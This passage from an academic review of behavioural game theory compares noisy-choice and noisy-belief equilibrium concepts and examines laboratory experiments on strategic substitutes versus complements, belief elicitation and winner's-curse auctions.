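where u(a) is the expected payoff from a and the sum runs over all the player's actions. At λ = 0, choices are completely random, and as λ grows they approach best replies. Players know exactly how often their rivals make each mistake. Goeree and Louis quote Crawford's objection that working out such an equilibrium is far harder than working out a Nash equilibrium, which makes it an odd description of people who make errors.

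Friedman's noisy belief equilibrium (NBE) puts the noise in beliefs instead. Each player draws a belief at random and best-replies to it. In a two-action game, the belief about how often the rival chooses an action is equally likely to be too high or too low, and higher beliefs become more likely if the rival chooses the action more often. Friedman and Ward (2019) combine NBE with QRE in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* and find in an experiment that noise in actions and noise in beliefs both matter.

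Neither kind of noise changes average output in the running Cournot example, as long as the limits on possible quantities hardly matter. Suppose firms' average output is m. With logit choices, a firm's output follows a normal distribution centred on its best reply, (1 − m)/2, with variance 1/(2λ). Beliefs that are symmetric around m also give an average output of (1 − m)/2. Setting this average equal to m gives m = 1/3 in both cases. The same argument gives an average price of 1 in the pricing game.

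Random error alone therefore doesn't explain why averages would be closer to equilibrium under substitutes. The errors must also lean in one direction, for example because there is more room to err upwards than downwards. The feedback between firms then shifts the average three times as far in the pricing game as in the Cournot game.

### Where the two kinds of noise part ways

Noise does change the average in the hawk–dove game, where dove is the better choice if the rival plays dove less than a third of the time. The comparisons below cover only equilibria in which both players behave alike, so in the Nash benchmark each plays dove with probability 1/3.

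Both QRE and NBE predict that players choose dove more than 1/3 of the time. If rivals played dove exactly 1/3 of the time, the two actions would be equally good, and a QRE player would choose each half the time. An NBE player would also choose dove half the time, because their belief about the rival's probability of playing dove would be below 1/3 half the time. The probability of dove must therefore rise above 1/3, making hawk more attractive, until players choose dove as often as their rivals do. Depending on the amount of noise, both concepts can produce any probability of dove between 1/3 and 1/2.

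For example, suppose a player's belief about the log odds of dove is normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. NBE then gives a dove probability of 39.5%. Logit QRE gives the same figure if λ is about 4.6. Nobody could tell the two apart from choices in this game alone. Friedman similarly proves that, within any single two-player, two-action game whose only equilibrium has both players mixing, NBE and a broad class of QRE models impose the same restrictions.

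QRE and NBE make different predictions when payoffs are rescaled. If every payoff is ten times as large, QRE with the same λ predicts fewer mistakes, and the probability of dove falls to 34.3%. NBE still predicts 39.5%, because rescaling doesn't affect which action is best given any belief. In an experiment by McKelvey and colleagues, rescaling payoffs didn't affect behaviour, which favours NBE. An analyst could restore QRE's original prediction by dividing λ by ten, but would then have to estimate λ separately for each game. Friedman shows that the problem extends beyond the logit formula, since any QRE that explains behaviour within a game must respond either to multiplying payoffs by a constant or to adding a constant to them.

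A different change favours QRE. Suppose two doves get 2.1 each instead of 1, slightly more than the 2 that a hawk gets from a dove. The game is still one of strategic substitutes, but dove is now better whatever the rival does. NBE predicts that everyone plays dove, since no belief justifies playing hawk. QRE with λ = 4.6 predicts that players choose hawk about 28% of the time, because hawk earns only slightly less than dove. In general, NBE rules out any action that isn't rationalizable, and Friedman and Ward note that many data sets contain such actions.

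### Predicting a set instead of a point

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2021) leave the formula for the noise unspecified. They require only that players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and that players' beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the true payoffs do. Beliefs can be wrong in any way that preserves this ranking.

Apart from boundary cases, the hawk–dove game has three solutions. In one, each player plays dove with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. A player may hold any belief that makes hawk the better action, even that the rival always plays dove. In the other two solutions, one player plays dove with a probability below 1/3 and the other with a probability above 1/2. These two solutions differ in which player is the likely hawk.

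The three solutions cover 36% of all possible pairs of probabilities. Goeree and Louis prove that the total share is never more than half in typical two-player games with two actions each, and that it shrinks quickly as the number of actions grows. They also prove that almost every point in these sets is a QRE for some form of noise that keeps better actions more likely. An analyst who can choose any such noise can therefore fit almost everything that M equilibrium allows and nothing outside it. Haile and colleagues showed that if the noise can favour particular actions, QRE can fit any behaviour in a single game.

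M equilibrium and BBE make opposite predictions when both hawk–dove players behave alike. In BBE, each plays dove with probability at most 1/3. In M equilibrium, and therefore in QRE, the probability is at least 1/3, as it is in NBE. If both players chose dove a quarter of the time, dove would be the better action but the less common one, which no well-behaved noise in choices can explain. If both chose dove more than a third of the time, that would count against BBE. M equilibrium and BBE agree only at the Nash equilibrium, so a symmetric hawk–dove experiment could distinguish them without measuring beliefs.

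### Two further patterns

*Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) uses "optimistic" differently from BBE. Its players hold correct beliefs about how rivals play but don't know how random shocks to the payoffs of their own actions move together. A shop, for example, sees its profit only at the price it charges, so it can't learn whether a good day for one price would also have been a good day for another. Players assume the pattern of shocks that gives the best available action the highest expected payoff.

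Gui and Taşkesen's model can differ from logit QRE in what it predicts when a player gains another option. Under logit QRE, the relative frequency of two actions depends only on their own payoffs. If two actions are equally good and a player gains an exact copy of one, the combined share of that action and its copy rises from a half to two-thirds. Gui and Taşkesen's model can avoid this effect. Its prediction has content only if the analyst fixes the distribution of the shock to each action separately, because with unrestricted beliefs the model can fit anything. The prediction also requires at least three actions, so it adds nothing to the comparison in hawk–dove, which has two.

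Most of these theories predict behavior poorly in one three-action game. In *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, Wolff (2023) had 168 people choose 27, 30 or 33. Each received the chosen amount only if the other player chose a different one. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, the frequencies are 26%, 34% and 40%. Standard QRE, level-k and cognitive hierarchy models also predict that the frequencies either rise or fall steadily from the lowest amount to the highest. The actual frequencies were 31%, 21% and 48%.

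Given those frequencies, 30 was the most profitable choice, with an expected payoff of 23.7, compared with 18.6 for 27 and 17.2 for 33. People therefore chose the best option least often and the worst one most often, which is the reverse of what M equilibrium requires. This pattern appeared in 13 of Wolff's 18 variants.

Wolff attributes the change of direction in the frequencies to about a quarter of the participants. They expect the other player to choose the middle option and often pick the lowest amount, even when that isn't the best reply to their belief. Without them, the frequencies would move steadily in one direction.

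## Experiments comparing substitutes with complements

When people set prices in laboratory markets, they tend to collude more than when they set quantities. Biased-belief equilibrium (BBE) offers one explanation. Prices are usually strategic complements and quantities strategic substitutes, and mistaken beliefs can support joint restraint under complements but not under substitutes. But price and quantity experiments also differ in their wording, in whether a higher choice helps or hurts the rival, and in how much players gain by colluding. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*, removed these differences, and Heller and Winter cite their results in support of BBE.

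### Two games with the same payoffs at stake

At Tilburg University, 110 students chose numbers between 0 and 28, with no mention of prices or quantities. Each student's payoff was a quadratic function of their own number and their partner's. When one partner's number rose by 1, the other's best reply fell by 0.30 under substitutes and rose by 0.30 under complements. In both cases, the Nash choice was 14 and yielded 27.71 points, while the joint optimum was 11.5 away from it and yielded 41.94. A player who best-replied to a fully cooperative partner earned 60.14.

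In about half the pairs in each game, a higher number helped the partner, so the joint optimum was 25.5, while in the rest it hurt the partner and the joint optimum was 2.5. The direction of this effect made no significant difference to cooperation, so Potters and Suetens pooled the results, giving 27 pairs under substitutes and 28 under complements. Partners stayed together for a trial round and 30 paid rounds. They knew when the game would end, and after each round they saw both choices and both payoffs.

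Potters and Suetens measure a pair's degree of cooperation as

(average choice − 14) / (joint optimum − 14).

This is 0 at the Nash equilibrium and 1 at the joint optimum. It is negative when a pair competes harder than at Nash.

| Average degree of cooperation | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, all 30 rounds | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| All pairs, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| All pairs, round 30 | −0.26 | 0.12 |
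| Pairs that reached stable full cooperation (11 in each game) | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Other pairs (16 and 17) | −0.08 | 0.20 |

Cooperation over the whole experiment was more than twice as high under complements as under substitutes, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference was not significant in the first round, so most of the gap developed as partners responded to each other.

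### Does this support biased-belief equilibrium?

The direction of the difference agrees with Heller and Winter's prediction, but the level of cooperation under substitutes does not. As in the Cournot game, a pair's degree of cooperation can't be above zero in a BBE under substitutes. Yet 11 of the 27 pairs (41%) settled at the joint optimum, where the degree of cooperation is about as far above zero as it can be. The average degree of 0.20 would also be impossible if every pair were in a BBE.

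At least eleven pairs were on the cooperative side of Nash. The article shows the other pairs' choices only in plots and group averages, but an exact count is possible from the data that Potters and Suetens have deposited.

Full cooperation wasn't harder to sustain under substitutes either. The same number of pairs achieved it in each game, and in the second half of the experiment those pairs had similar degrees of cooperation, 0.85 under substitutes and 0.93 under complements. Pairs took longer to reach full cooperation under substitutes, 14 rounds on average compared with 7 under complements. Most of the overall difference in cooperation between the games comes from pairs that never reached it.

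Heller and Winter could reply that BBE describes a game played once, whereas these partners met 30 times and could reward or punish each other. The last round supports this reply. Cooperation collapsed once it could no longer influence the partner, and the average degrees of cooperation, −0.26 under substitutes and 0.12 under complements, are on the sides of Nash that BBE allows. But a simpler mistake would produce the same signs. A player who fails to foresee the partner's last-round defection, and best-replies to full cooperation instead, has a degree of cooperation of −0.30 under substitutes and +0.30 under complements. Explaining that mistake doesn't require a theory of why false beliefs are profitable.

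Beliefs can't explain all the last-round choices. Under substitutes, even a player who expected the most generous possible choice from their partner would have no reason to go below −0.36. The pairs that had never reached stable cooperation averaged −0.40, so some players must have either given up money to hurt their partner or misunderstood the payoffs.

### Reciprocity and mixed pairs

Potters and Suetens explain the difference between the games without appealing to mistaken beliefs. Suppose one partner always cooperates fully and the other best-replies. Under complements, the best-replier moves part of the way towards the cooperator, and the pair's degree of cooperation is 0.65. Under substitutes, the best-replier moves in the opposite direction, and the degree of cooperation is 0.35. The same mixture of people therefore looks more cooperative under complements. Haltiwanger and Waldman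 found the same effect in mixtures of naive and sophisticated agents, where the naive agents correspond to the cooperators here.

The gap between partners' choices averaged 4.4 under substitutes and 1.6 under complements, which fits this account. A simulation with cooperative and non-cooperative types also reproduces the main patterns, although Potters and Suetens had to add some spiteful play to get negative degrees of cooperation.

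Reciprocity helps to explain why some pairs cooperated under substitutes. Some players evidently responded to a partner's cooperative move with one of their own, even though the payoffs rewarded exploiting it. When one partner changed their number by 1, the other changed theirs in the next round by an average of 0.14 in the same direction, although the best reply would have moved by 0.30 in the opposite direction. Under complements, the average response was 0.31. Among pairs that never reached stable cooperation, the average response was 0.06 under substitutes, indistinguishable from zero, and 0.28 under complements.

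### When the end is uncertain

The result changes when players don't know which round will be the last. Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2016), in *Cooperation in Indefinitely Repeated Games of Strategic Complements and Substitutes*, find no difference in average choices between the two games, but they find that players choose the joint optimum more often under substitutes. Since the averages are the same, the remaining choices must have been less cooperative under substitutes.

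The published version, *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, reports that first-round choices are also significantly more cooperative under substitutes, though this lead doesn't last. It attributes the early lead to cooperation being less risky under substitutes. The same was true in the earlier Tilburg experiment, where the payoff formulas give a player who cooperates fully with a best-replying partner about 10.6 points under substitutes but 5.9 under complements. Potters and Suetens had noted that this might lead one to expect less cooperation under complements, but they found more.

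This is a problem for using repeated games as evidence for BBE. The prediction that restraint is harder to sustain under substitutes depends on how a rival's beliefs would respond, but the risk of cooperating with someone who doesn't can have the opposite effect. Small changes in the experimental design seem to determine which effect is stronger.

Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018), in *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, isolate one such change by varying whether players in indefinitely repeated games can revise their strategies. Revision opportunities lead to more collusion under complements but make no difference under substitutes. This result fits BBE, where a rival's reactions can support restraint only under complements. It also fits the account based on mixed pairs, because a best-replier who can adjust will follow a cooperative partner only under complements.

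### New partners and different wording

Changing partners every round makes long-term cooperation much harder. In *Framing and repeated competition*, Masiliūnas and Nax (2020) had 288 people play for 20 rounds in groups of four, each round against a randomly chosen member of their group. Players chose a number from 0 to 1,000, and higher numbers were more competitive. The benchmarks were again the same in both games, with the joint optimum at 0, the Nash choice at 250, and a player's greatest advantage over the opponent at 500. The best replies had a slope of −1/4 in the substitutes game and +1/4 in the complements game.

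A third game was a contest in which players divided a prize in proportion to what they spent. A player's best reply in this game first rises with the opponent's spending and then falls. Each game had two versions of the instructions. The neutral version referred to an "action" and the "other participant". In the economic version, players in the substitutes and complements games chose a quantity to produce and faced a "competitor", while players in the contest bought tokens to win a share of a prize.

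| Average choice (Nash = 250) | Economic wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 322 | 201 |
| Substitutes | 251 | 238 |
| Contest | 249 | 214 |

With economic wording, people were more cooperative under substitutes than under complements, the reverse of what Potters and Suetens found. With neutral wording, the difference wasn't significant. Masiliūnas and Nax suggest that changing partners removed the incentive to lead others towards cooperation, so complementarity could amplify competitive behaviour instead.

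BBE with monotone beliefs also rules out average choices above 250 under complements, because each player should be at least as cooperative as the best reply. But the experiment isn't a fair test of this, because players could hardly recognise an unusual opponent and adapt to them, as BBE requires. It does show that people can compete too hard under complements when the wording suggests rivalry, which a general tendency towards wishful thinking wouldn't predict.

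The wording could change what players expect of the opponent, how much they want to beat the opponent, or both. A wish to beat the opponent raises choices in both games. Expecting a more competitive opponent raises a player's choice under complements but lowers it under substitutes. The economic wording raised the average choice by 121 under complements and by a statistically insignificant 13 under substitutes, which suggests that it changed both and that the two effects partly offset each other under substitutes.

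Masiliūnas and Nax conclude that the wording worked mostly by changing beliefs. Their estimates support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The typical error of their model is 140.2 when both beliefs and preferences can change, 144.1 when only beliefs can, and 143.4 when only preferences can. So preferences alone fit slightly better than beliefs alone, and the combined model improves little on either. They also estimate a second model, in which players update their beliefs after each round. They report that economic wording made initial beliefs more competitive in every game, but their table of estimates shows the opposite for the contest (623 with economic wording and 741 with neutral wording).

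Learning is easier to see. The estimated effect of the wording under complements fell from 165 in the first round to 77 in the last, as one would expect if players corrected their beliefs. Between rounds, players moved partly towards the best reply to their last opponent's choice and partly towards the choice of whichever player had earned more. Masiliūnas and Nax can't say which tendency was stronger.

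The averages also illustrate how errors cancel under substitutes. With either wording, the averages under substitutes were within 12 of the Nash choice, but individual choices weren't especially accurate. In the last ten rounds, only 16% to 18% of choices under substitutes were close to the Nash choice (within 5% of the range between the joint optimum and the most competitive benchmark), compared with 21% to 44% under complements. The averages alone would wrongly suggest that players learned the equilibrium best under substitutes.

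### A Cournot market that drifts into collusion

Experience can matter far more than is visible in 20 or 30 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (2013), Daniel Friedman, Huck and colleagues ran a Cournot experiment with 1,200 periods of four seconds each. (Daniel Friedman is not the Friedman who proposed noisy belief equilibrium.) The 72 participants played in markets with two or three firms and changed rivals after every 400 periods. Nobody told them how profits depended on quantities, but after each period they saw what every firm in their market had produced and earned.

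| Median | Quantity, two firms | Profit, two firms | Quantity, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 23.7 | 3.46 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 35.5 | 3.11 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 63.1 | 2.74 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 68.5 | 2.08 |
| *Nash equilibrium* | 3.00 | 40.0 | 2.67 |
| *Perfect competition* | 6.00 | 10.0 | 4.00 |
| *Joint optimum* | 0.10 | 69.0 | 0.10 |

After 50 periods, when most earlier experiments stopped, firms were still producing well above the Nash quantity. With two firms, output then fell past the Nash level without pausing and came close to the joint optimum. With three firms, it fell more slowly and remained far from full collusion.

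The early overproduction resembles what BBE predicts for Cournot competition, but BBE can't explain it here. In this market, the price is 120 divided by total output and each unit costs 10, so the best reply to a rival that produces q is

2√(3q) − q.

The best reply rises with the rival's output q until q = 3 and falls afterwards. Over the allowed quantities it lies between about 1 and 3, so no belief about the rival's output justifies producing 4.54 or 0.28. Therefore, a theory in which players know the profit function and best-reply to a belief about their rival's current output cannot explain either the competitive or the collusive phase.

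It is more plausible that participants misjudged how the price responded to their output, since they had to work this out for themselves. In a naive analytics equilibrium (NAE), two firms that each estimate their own effect on the price at α times its true value each produce 6 − 3α, so an output of 4.54 corresponds to an α of about 0.49. However, Friedman and colleagues find that the way participants adjusted their output points to imitation. At any price above cost, the firm that sells more earns more, so people who copy the most profitable firm keep raising output until nobody makes a profit.

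In the first 50 periods of two-firm markets, participants closed an estimated 59% of the gap between their own quantity and the highest one in the market, and showed no separate tendency to match their rival. In the last 50 periods, that estimate fell to 10% and was no longer significant, while participants closed 32% of the gap to their rival's quantity, whether it was higher or lower than their own. They also tended to continue a change that had raised their profit and reverse one that had lowered it.

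Matching makes restraint profitable, as in Heller and Winter's examples of collusion. In those examples, each firm needs a false belief that makes matching look like a best reply, whereas these participants could match without any particular belief about the future. Some probably did look ahead, though, because cooperation broke down near the end of each block of 400 periods.

The collusion also isn't clear evidence against BBE's prediction for substitutes. The two-firm markets colluded at outputs below 3, where a firm's best reply rises with its rival's output, which makes quantities strategic complements. The three-firm markets are closer to a counterexample. At their final median output of 2.08, a firm's two rivals together produced about 4.2, so quantities were still substitutes. But Heller and Winter's result is for two players, and these firms met hundreds of times.

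A quiz at the end of some sessions showed that participants had learned little about best replies. All 12 who answered the two-firm questions knew that a firm could profit by producing more than a rival that held its output down to 1.15. But when asked whether producing 3 or 6 would earn more against a rival producing 3, all 12 chose 6, which earns 30, while 3 earns 40. NAE predicts errors in this direction for a quantity game. The error may also reflect participants' experience, since they had spent most of their time at very low outputs, where producing more than the rival does raise profit.

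None of these experiments directly tests BBE or NAE. A test of BBE would require players who meet only once but know something about how each opponent tends to behave. A test of NAE would require players to estimate their own demand, and the experimenter would need to compare the profits of accurate and inaccurate players after their rivals had reacted.

### Guessing games with negative feedback

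Guessing games rule out most of the alternative explanations. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a target wins a prize. Because the prize is fixed, players can't gain as a group by cooperating. If they play only once, they also have no earlier choices to imitate, match, reciprocate or learn from.

In the usual guessing game, the target rises with the average guess, so guesses are strategic complements. *Guessing with negative feedback* (Sutan and Willinger, 2009) compares this game with one in which the target falls as the average rises, which makes guesses strategic substitutes. It finds that guesses are closer to equilibrium in the second game, even though the estimated number of reasoning steps is the same in both.

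*Why do we guess better in negative feedback situations* (Sutan and Willinger, 2005) describes an earlier experiment with 128 people in groups of eight. In nine of the groups, the target was 100 minus two-thirds of the average, so the equilibrium was 60. The average first guess was 56.5, and from the fifth round on, more than 82% of guesses were between 58.7 and 61.1. In four groups with positive feedback and the same equilibrium, guesses rose towards 60 but were still below it after ten rounds.

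An average of 56.5 could result from large errors that cancel out. Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, therefore measure how far each person's guess is from equilibrium. Their 1,432 participants played the complements and substitutes versions once each, with the order reversed in half of the sessions and no feedback in between. The target was 20 plus two-thirds of the other players' average under complements, and 100 minus two-thirds of it under substitutes. The equilibrium was 60 in both games.

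| Group size | Average distance from 60, substitutes | Average distance from 60, complements | Extra distance under complements, same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.9 | 21.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 24.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 24.7 | 25.6 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 18.4 | 28.3 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 25.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 23.4 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 11.0 |
| Not known to players | 15.5 | 21.0 | 7.8 |

The two middle columns cover only the first game each person played. The article gives the same mean and standard deviation under complements for groups of 6 and 16, so one of those entries may be a copying error. The last column still shows a clear difference for both sizes. Guesses are significantly closer to equilibrium under substitutes in groups of five or more, but not in smaller groups.

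The damping of common errors doesn't by itself explain this, because it brings the average guess, but not individual guesses, closer to equilibrium. Level-k reasoning doesn't either, because in large groups it puts each level's guess equally far from 60 in both games.

A cognitive hierarchy model predicts that individual guesses will be closer to equilibrium under substitutes than under complements, because players expect a mixture of opponents whose errors partly cancel. Suppose the equilibrium is 60 and players take an average of 1.5 thinking steps. In a large group, a two-step player under substitutes expects an average guess of 60 and so guesses exactly 60, while the same player under complements guesses 54.7. Hanaki and colleagues prove that in large groups the typical distance from equilibrium is greater under complements for any cognitive hierarchy in which every number of thinking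 steps occurs.

The theory correctly predicts that guesses will be further from 60 under complements than under substitutes, but it underestimates the difference. With 1.5 steps, it implies an average distance of about 8 under substitutes and 10 under complements. In groups of eight, the actual distances were 9 and 23. Random guesses would be about 26 away on average, so guesses under complements were scarcely better than random, as were guesses in small groups in either game. People in larger groups seem to have understood the substitutes game much better, and a model that assumes the same kind of thinking in both games can't explain why.

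Sutan and Willinger's explanation is that reasoning is more informative under negative feedback. Each step rules out numbers on the opposite side of the equilibrium from the previous step, so players' thinking repeatedly crosses the equilibrium. But their 2005 calculation compares this with a positive-feedback game whose equilibrium is zero, where reasoning rules out numbers only from above. In the positive-feedback game with an equilibrium of 60, each step rules out numbers on both sides. After two steps, the numbers from 33.3 to 77.8 remain in both that game and the negative-feedback game. If negative feedback makes the equilibrium easier to find, the reason must be how people search rather than how many numbers the reasoning rules out.

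Repeated experiments with other tasks show a similar difference. Hanaki and colleagues describe studies in which groups of six forecast a price that depends on their forecasts. When high forecasts lower the price, it quickly converges to equilibrium. When high forecasts raise it, the price often swings widely, as in a bubble and crash. Learning can contribute to these results, since participants see past prices, but it can't explain the difference in guessing games that people play once.

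The lack of a difference between the two games in groups of two has no bearing on Cournot duopoly. With two players, whoever guesses closer to 60 wins under either rule, so the games are identical and guessing 60 can never lose. The results for groups of three and four are more puzzling, because Hanaki and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, when it allows for noisy choices, predicts a difference for every group size they calculate above two. Yet people in these groups guessed almost equally badly in both games. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that people may think differently when they face only a few opponents. If so, the results for larger groups would be less applicable to markets with three or four firms.

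## Experiments that measure or fix beliefs

The same choice can come from a false belief, a careless reply to a correct belief, or a wish for something other than money. Experimenters can separate these explanations by paying people to state their beliefs, or by replacing the rival with an opponent whose behaviour the player already knows.

### Asking people what they expect

Friedman and Ward asked students at Columbia and Barnard to state their beliefs about the same games several times. In each game, player 1 chose up or down and player 2 chose left or right. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

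| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 20 |
| Down | 0, 20 | 20, 0 |

Player 1 wants to play up when player 2 plays left, and down when player 2 plays right. Player 2 wants to play right when player 1 plays up, and left when player 1 plays down. One player's best reply therefore slopes upward and the other's slopes downward, which makes the game mixed.

The experiment used six values of X between 1 and 80. Player 2's payoffs don't depend on X, so in the Nash equilibrium player 1 chooses up half the time for every X, which keeps player 2 indifferent. Player 2 chooses left with probability 20/(20 + X), which is 20% when X is 80 and 95% when X is 1.

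In the main treatment, 110 people first played 20 rounds against changing partners. They then played 40 more rounds against choices that other people had made in the first stage. Before choosing in each of these later rounds, they stated the probability that such an opponent had chosen a particular action. Each value of X came up five times in this stage, with other games in between, and nobody saw any results until the end. Players therefore had no new information between reports, and no reason to think that their opponents were learning.

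The payment rule rewarded honest reports. Such a rule draws a random percentage after the player states a belief. If the percentage is higher than the stated belief, the player gets a lottery ticket with that chance of winning. Otherwise, the player wins if the opponent took the action in question. Suppose a player thinks the probability is 60% but reports 80%. If the draw is 70%, the player keeps a bet with a 60% chance of winning and misses a ticket with a 70% chance. Understating the belief can also lower the chance of winning, so an honest report is best whatever the player's attitude to risk.

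### How much beliefs vary

The same person often gave quite different answers when asked the same question five times. On average, a person's highest and lowest reports were 25 percentage points apart for player 1 and 21 for player 2. Removing any steady trend from each person's reports reduces these figures only to 21 and 18. Differences between people were even larger.

Careless reporting could explain some of this variation but not all of it, because changes in a person's reports predicted that person's choices. They wouldn't have if the person had held one fixed belief and reported it inaccurately. When player 2's reported probability of up rose by one point, the chance that player 2 chose left fell by between 0.4 and 1 point. This was true even for reports at least 30 points away from 50%, the probability at which player 2's best reply changes.

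Friedman and Ward then compare noise in beliefs with noise in choices. They first hold each person's belief about a game at its median and let only the choice vary. These predictions miss each action's actual frequency by an average of 11 points for player 1 and 13 for player 2. When they instead let beliefs vary and assume everyone best responds to them, the errors are 11 and 16 points. Predicting random play would give errors of 36 and 41. Four people playing as player 2 almost always chose the worse action given their stated beliefs. Without them, the predictions based on noisy beliefs are slightly more accurate than those based on noisy choices.

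The source of the noise matters when an economist uses one game to predict another. Friedman and Ward construct an example in which players of a game like this one choose the better action only 60% of the time. They choose it 95% of the time in a second task that has the same average payoffs but in which the rival's action doesn't matter. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) fitted to the first game treats all the mistakes as noisy choices, so it predicts 60% for the second task too.

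When X is 80, QRE and noisy belief equilibrium (NBE) each allow 15% of all possible pairs of choice probabilities, while a model with both kinds of noise allows 51%. Choices alone would rarely contradict the combined model, but stated beliefs can.

### Which assumptions fail

The reports make it possible to test the assumptions of QRE and NBE one at a time. In the table, "holds" means that the data don't reject the assumption.

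| Assumption | Concept | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises | QRE | holds | holds |
| Players choose the better action more than half the time | QRE | holds only if utility is curved | holds |
| Beliefs move in the same direction as the rival's behaviour | NBE | holds | holds, with one exception in 15 pairs of games |
| Beliefs are centred on the truth | NBE | holds | fails |

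The failure in the last row is large. People in the role of player 2 thought player 1 would overwhelmingly choose up when X was high and down when X was low, but player 1's actual choices were much closer to an even split. This also contradicts QRE, which requires beliefs to be exactly right.

Careless reporting can't account for the bias if reports are as likely to be above a person's true belief as below it. Suppose true beliefs are centred on player 1's actual behaviour, so half of them are too high. Even if everyone in that half reports too high a belief, and half of the others do so by mistake, at most three-quarters of reports would be too high. In the game with X = 80, far more than three-quarters were.

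As long as player 2 is right about which action player 1 takes more often, this exaggeration doesn't change player 2's best reply. But it does make player 2 expect too high a payoff. A player 2 who puts the probability of up at 80% expects to earn 16 by choosing right, but will earn only 11 on average if the true figure is 55%. This optimism had no strategic value in the experiment, because the opponents had already chosen and couldn't respond to it.

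Friedman and Ward's explanation is that the payoff X catches both players' attention. Player 2 notices that X makes one of player 1's actions attractive, expects player 1 to take it, and stops there. Player 1 notices the same thing but must also consider how player 2 will react. People in the role of player 1 did take longer to answer. Towards the end of the session, everyone played both sides of a few other games, and those who had been player 1 until then reasoned further in them. Since roles were assigned at random, the role itself seems to have made people think harder. A level-k model that gives each person a fixed number of steps of reasoning would miss this effect.

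The other doubtful entry in the table concerns player 1. When X is 80, player 1 should prefer up whenever the chance of left is above 20%. But people chose up more than half the time only when they believed that chance was above about 35%. Friedman and Ward's 2020 draft counts such cases as violations of the assumption. The 2024 version attributes them to curved utility, and one estimate of the curvature removes the violations in all six games.

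This repair is less convincing than it looks, because ordinary risk aversion can't produce the curvature it needs. A switch at 35% implies that players value a payoff of 80 at only about 1.9 times a payoff of 20. But the payoffs were percentage chances of winning $10, and people who maximise expected utility value an 80% chance at exactly four times a 20% chance, however risk-averse they are. Friedman and Ward acknowledge this, and their 2020 draft discusses other possible explanations.

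### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

In Friedman and Ward's experiment, people chose the best reply to their stated belief 64% of the time as player 1 and 85% of the time as player 2. Choosing at random would give 50%. Player 2 has the easier task, because the best reply depends only on whether player 1 is more likely to choose up or down. Nyarko and Schotter had found a 75% rate in a similar game that people played many times with feedback.

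A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that people reply badly to their beliefs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) reported that people's choices were systematically inconsistent with the beliefs they stated. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, point out that people may fail to best-reply, or they may form one belief when they choose and another when someone asks them.

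Asking people to state their beliefs can also change how they play. In Friedman and Ward's main treatment, people in the role of player 1 became less likely to choose the action that looks better against a random opponent (up when X is above 20, down when it is below) once they had to state beliefs. A control group of 54 people played both stages without stating beliefs, and their behaviour didn't change. The questions therefore seem to have made player 1 think further ahead, but they had no clear effect on player 2.

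This makes player 1's accurate beliefs harder to interpret. People in that role may have predicted their opponents well only because the experimenters had asked them to think about those opponents. The evidence of bias in player 2's beliefs is stronger, because the questions didn't noticeably change how player 2 played, and those beliefs were about choices player 1 had made before anyone asked about beliefs.

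### Bidding against oneself

Experimenters don't need to ask subjects for their beliefs about a rival if they replace the rival with an opponent whose strategy the subjects know. Most experiments of this kind study the winner's curse, in which the winner of a common-value auction pays more than the object is worth. In these auctions, the object has the same value for everyone, but each bidder has only partial information about that value.

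Bids in ordinary auctions can fit a theory of false beliefs without showing that bidders hold false beliefs. Cohen and Li discuss a 1997 experiment by Avery and Kagel in which each of two bidders saw a number between 1 and 4, and the object was worth the sum of the two numbers. A bidder with number x should bid 2x in the symmetric equilibrium, while a fully cursed bidder bids x + 2.5. Inexperienced bidders' average bids were close to 1.13x + 2.64, and experienced bidders' were close to 1.34x + 1.99. Both are closer to the cursed prediction. But a bidder who knew exactly how the rival bid, and failed to consider what winning implied about the rival's number, could have made the same bids.

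Ivanov and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these possibilities. Two bidders each see a whole number from 0 to 10, and the object is worth the larger of the two. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid. Bidding below your own number never helps you, and it can lose you an object worth more than you would have paid. If your rival never bids below their number, bidding above yours can't help you either. It changes the outcome only when the rival's bid lies between your number and your bid, and you then pay at least as much as the object is worth. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both players bid their own numbers.

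A fully cursed bidder ignores the link between the rival's bid and the rival's number. With number x, this bidder bids the object's average value given x alone,

(x² + x + 110)/22,

which is 5 when x is 0, about 5.9 when x is 4 and 10 when x is 10. A level-1 bidder who expects the rival to bid at random makes the same bids.

The 134 participants, all students at Ohio State University, first played 11 auctions against one another without feedback, receiving each number once. They then played another 11 against a computer that copied their own earlier bids. A fully cursed bidder with number 4 who bids 5.9 again in the second part beats the computer whenever the computer has a number from 0 to 3, and then pays between 5.00 and 5.55 for an object worth 4. Bidding 4 would avoid these losses. People who overbid because of a false belief about others should therefore bid less against the computer.

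The experiment had three treatments. In one, people had to remember their earlier bids, and in another, the computer displayed them. In the third, nobody could bid below their own number in either part. The table covers the people who overbid in at least 6 of the first 11 auctions, not counting bids above 10.

| Treatment | Participants | Overbidders in part one | Still overbidders in part two | Switched to bidding their number or less |
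|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bids not shown | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier bids shown | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below one's number | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

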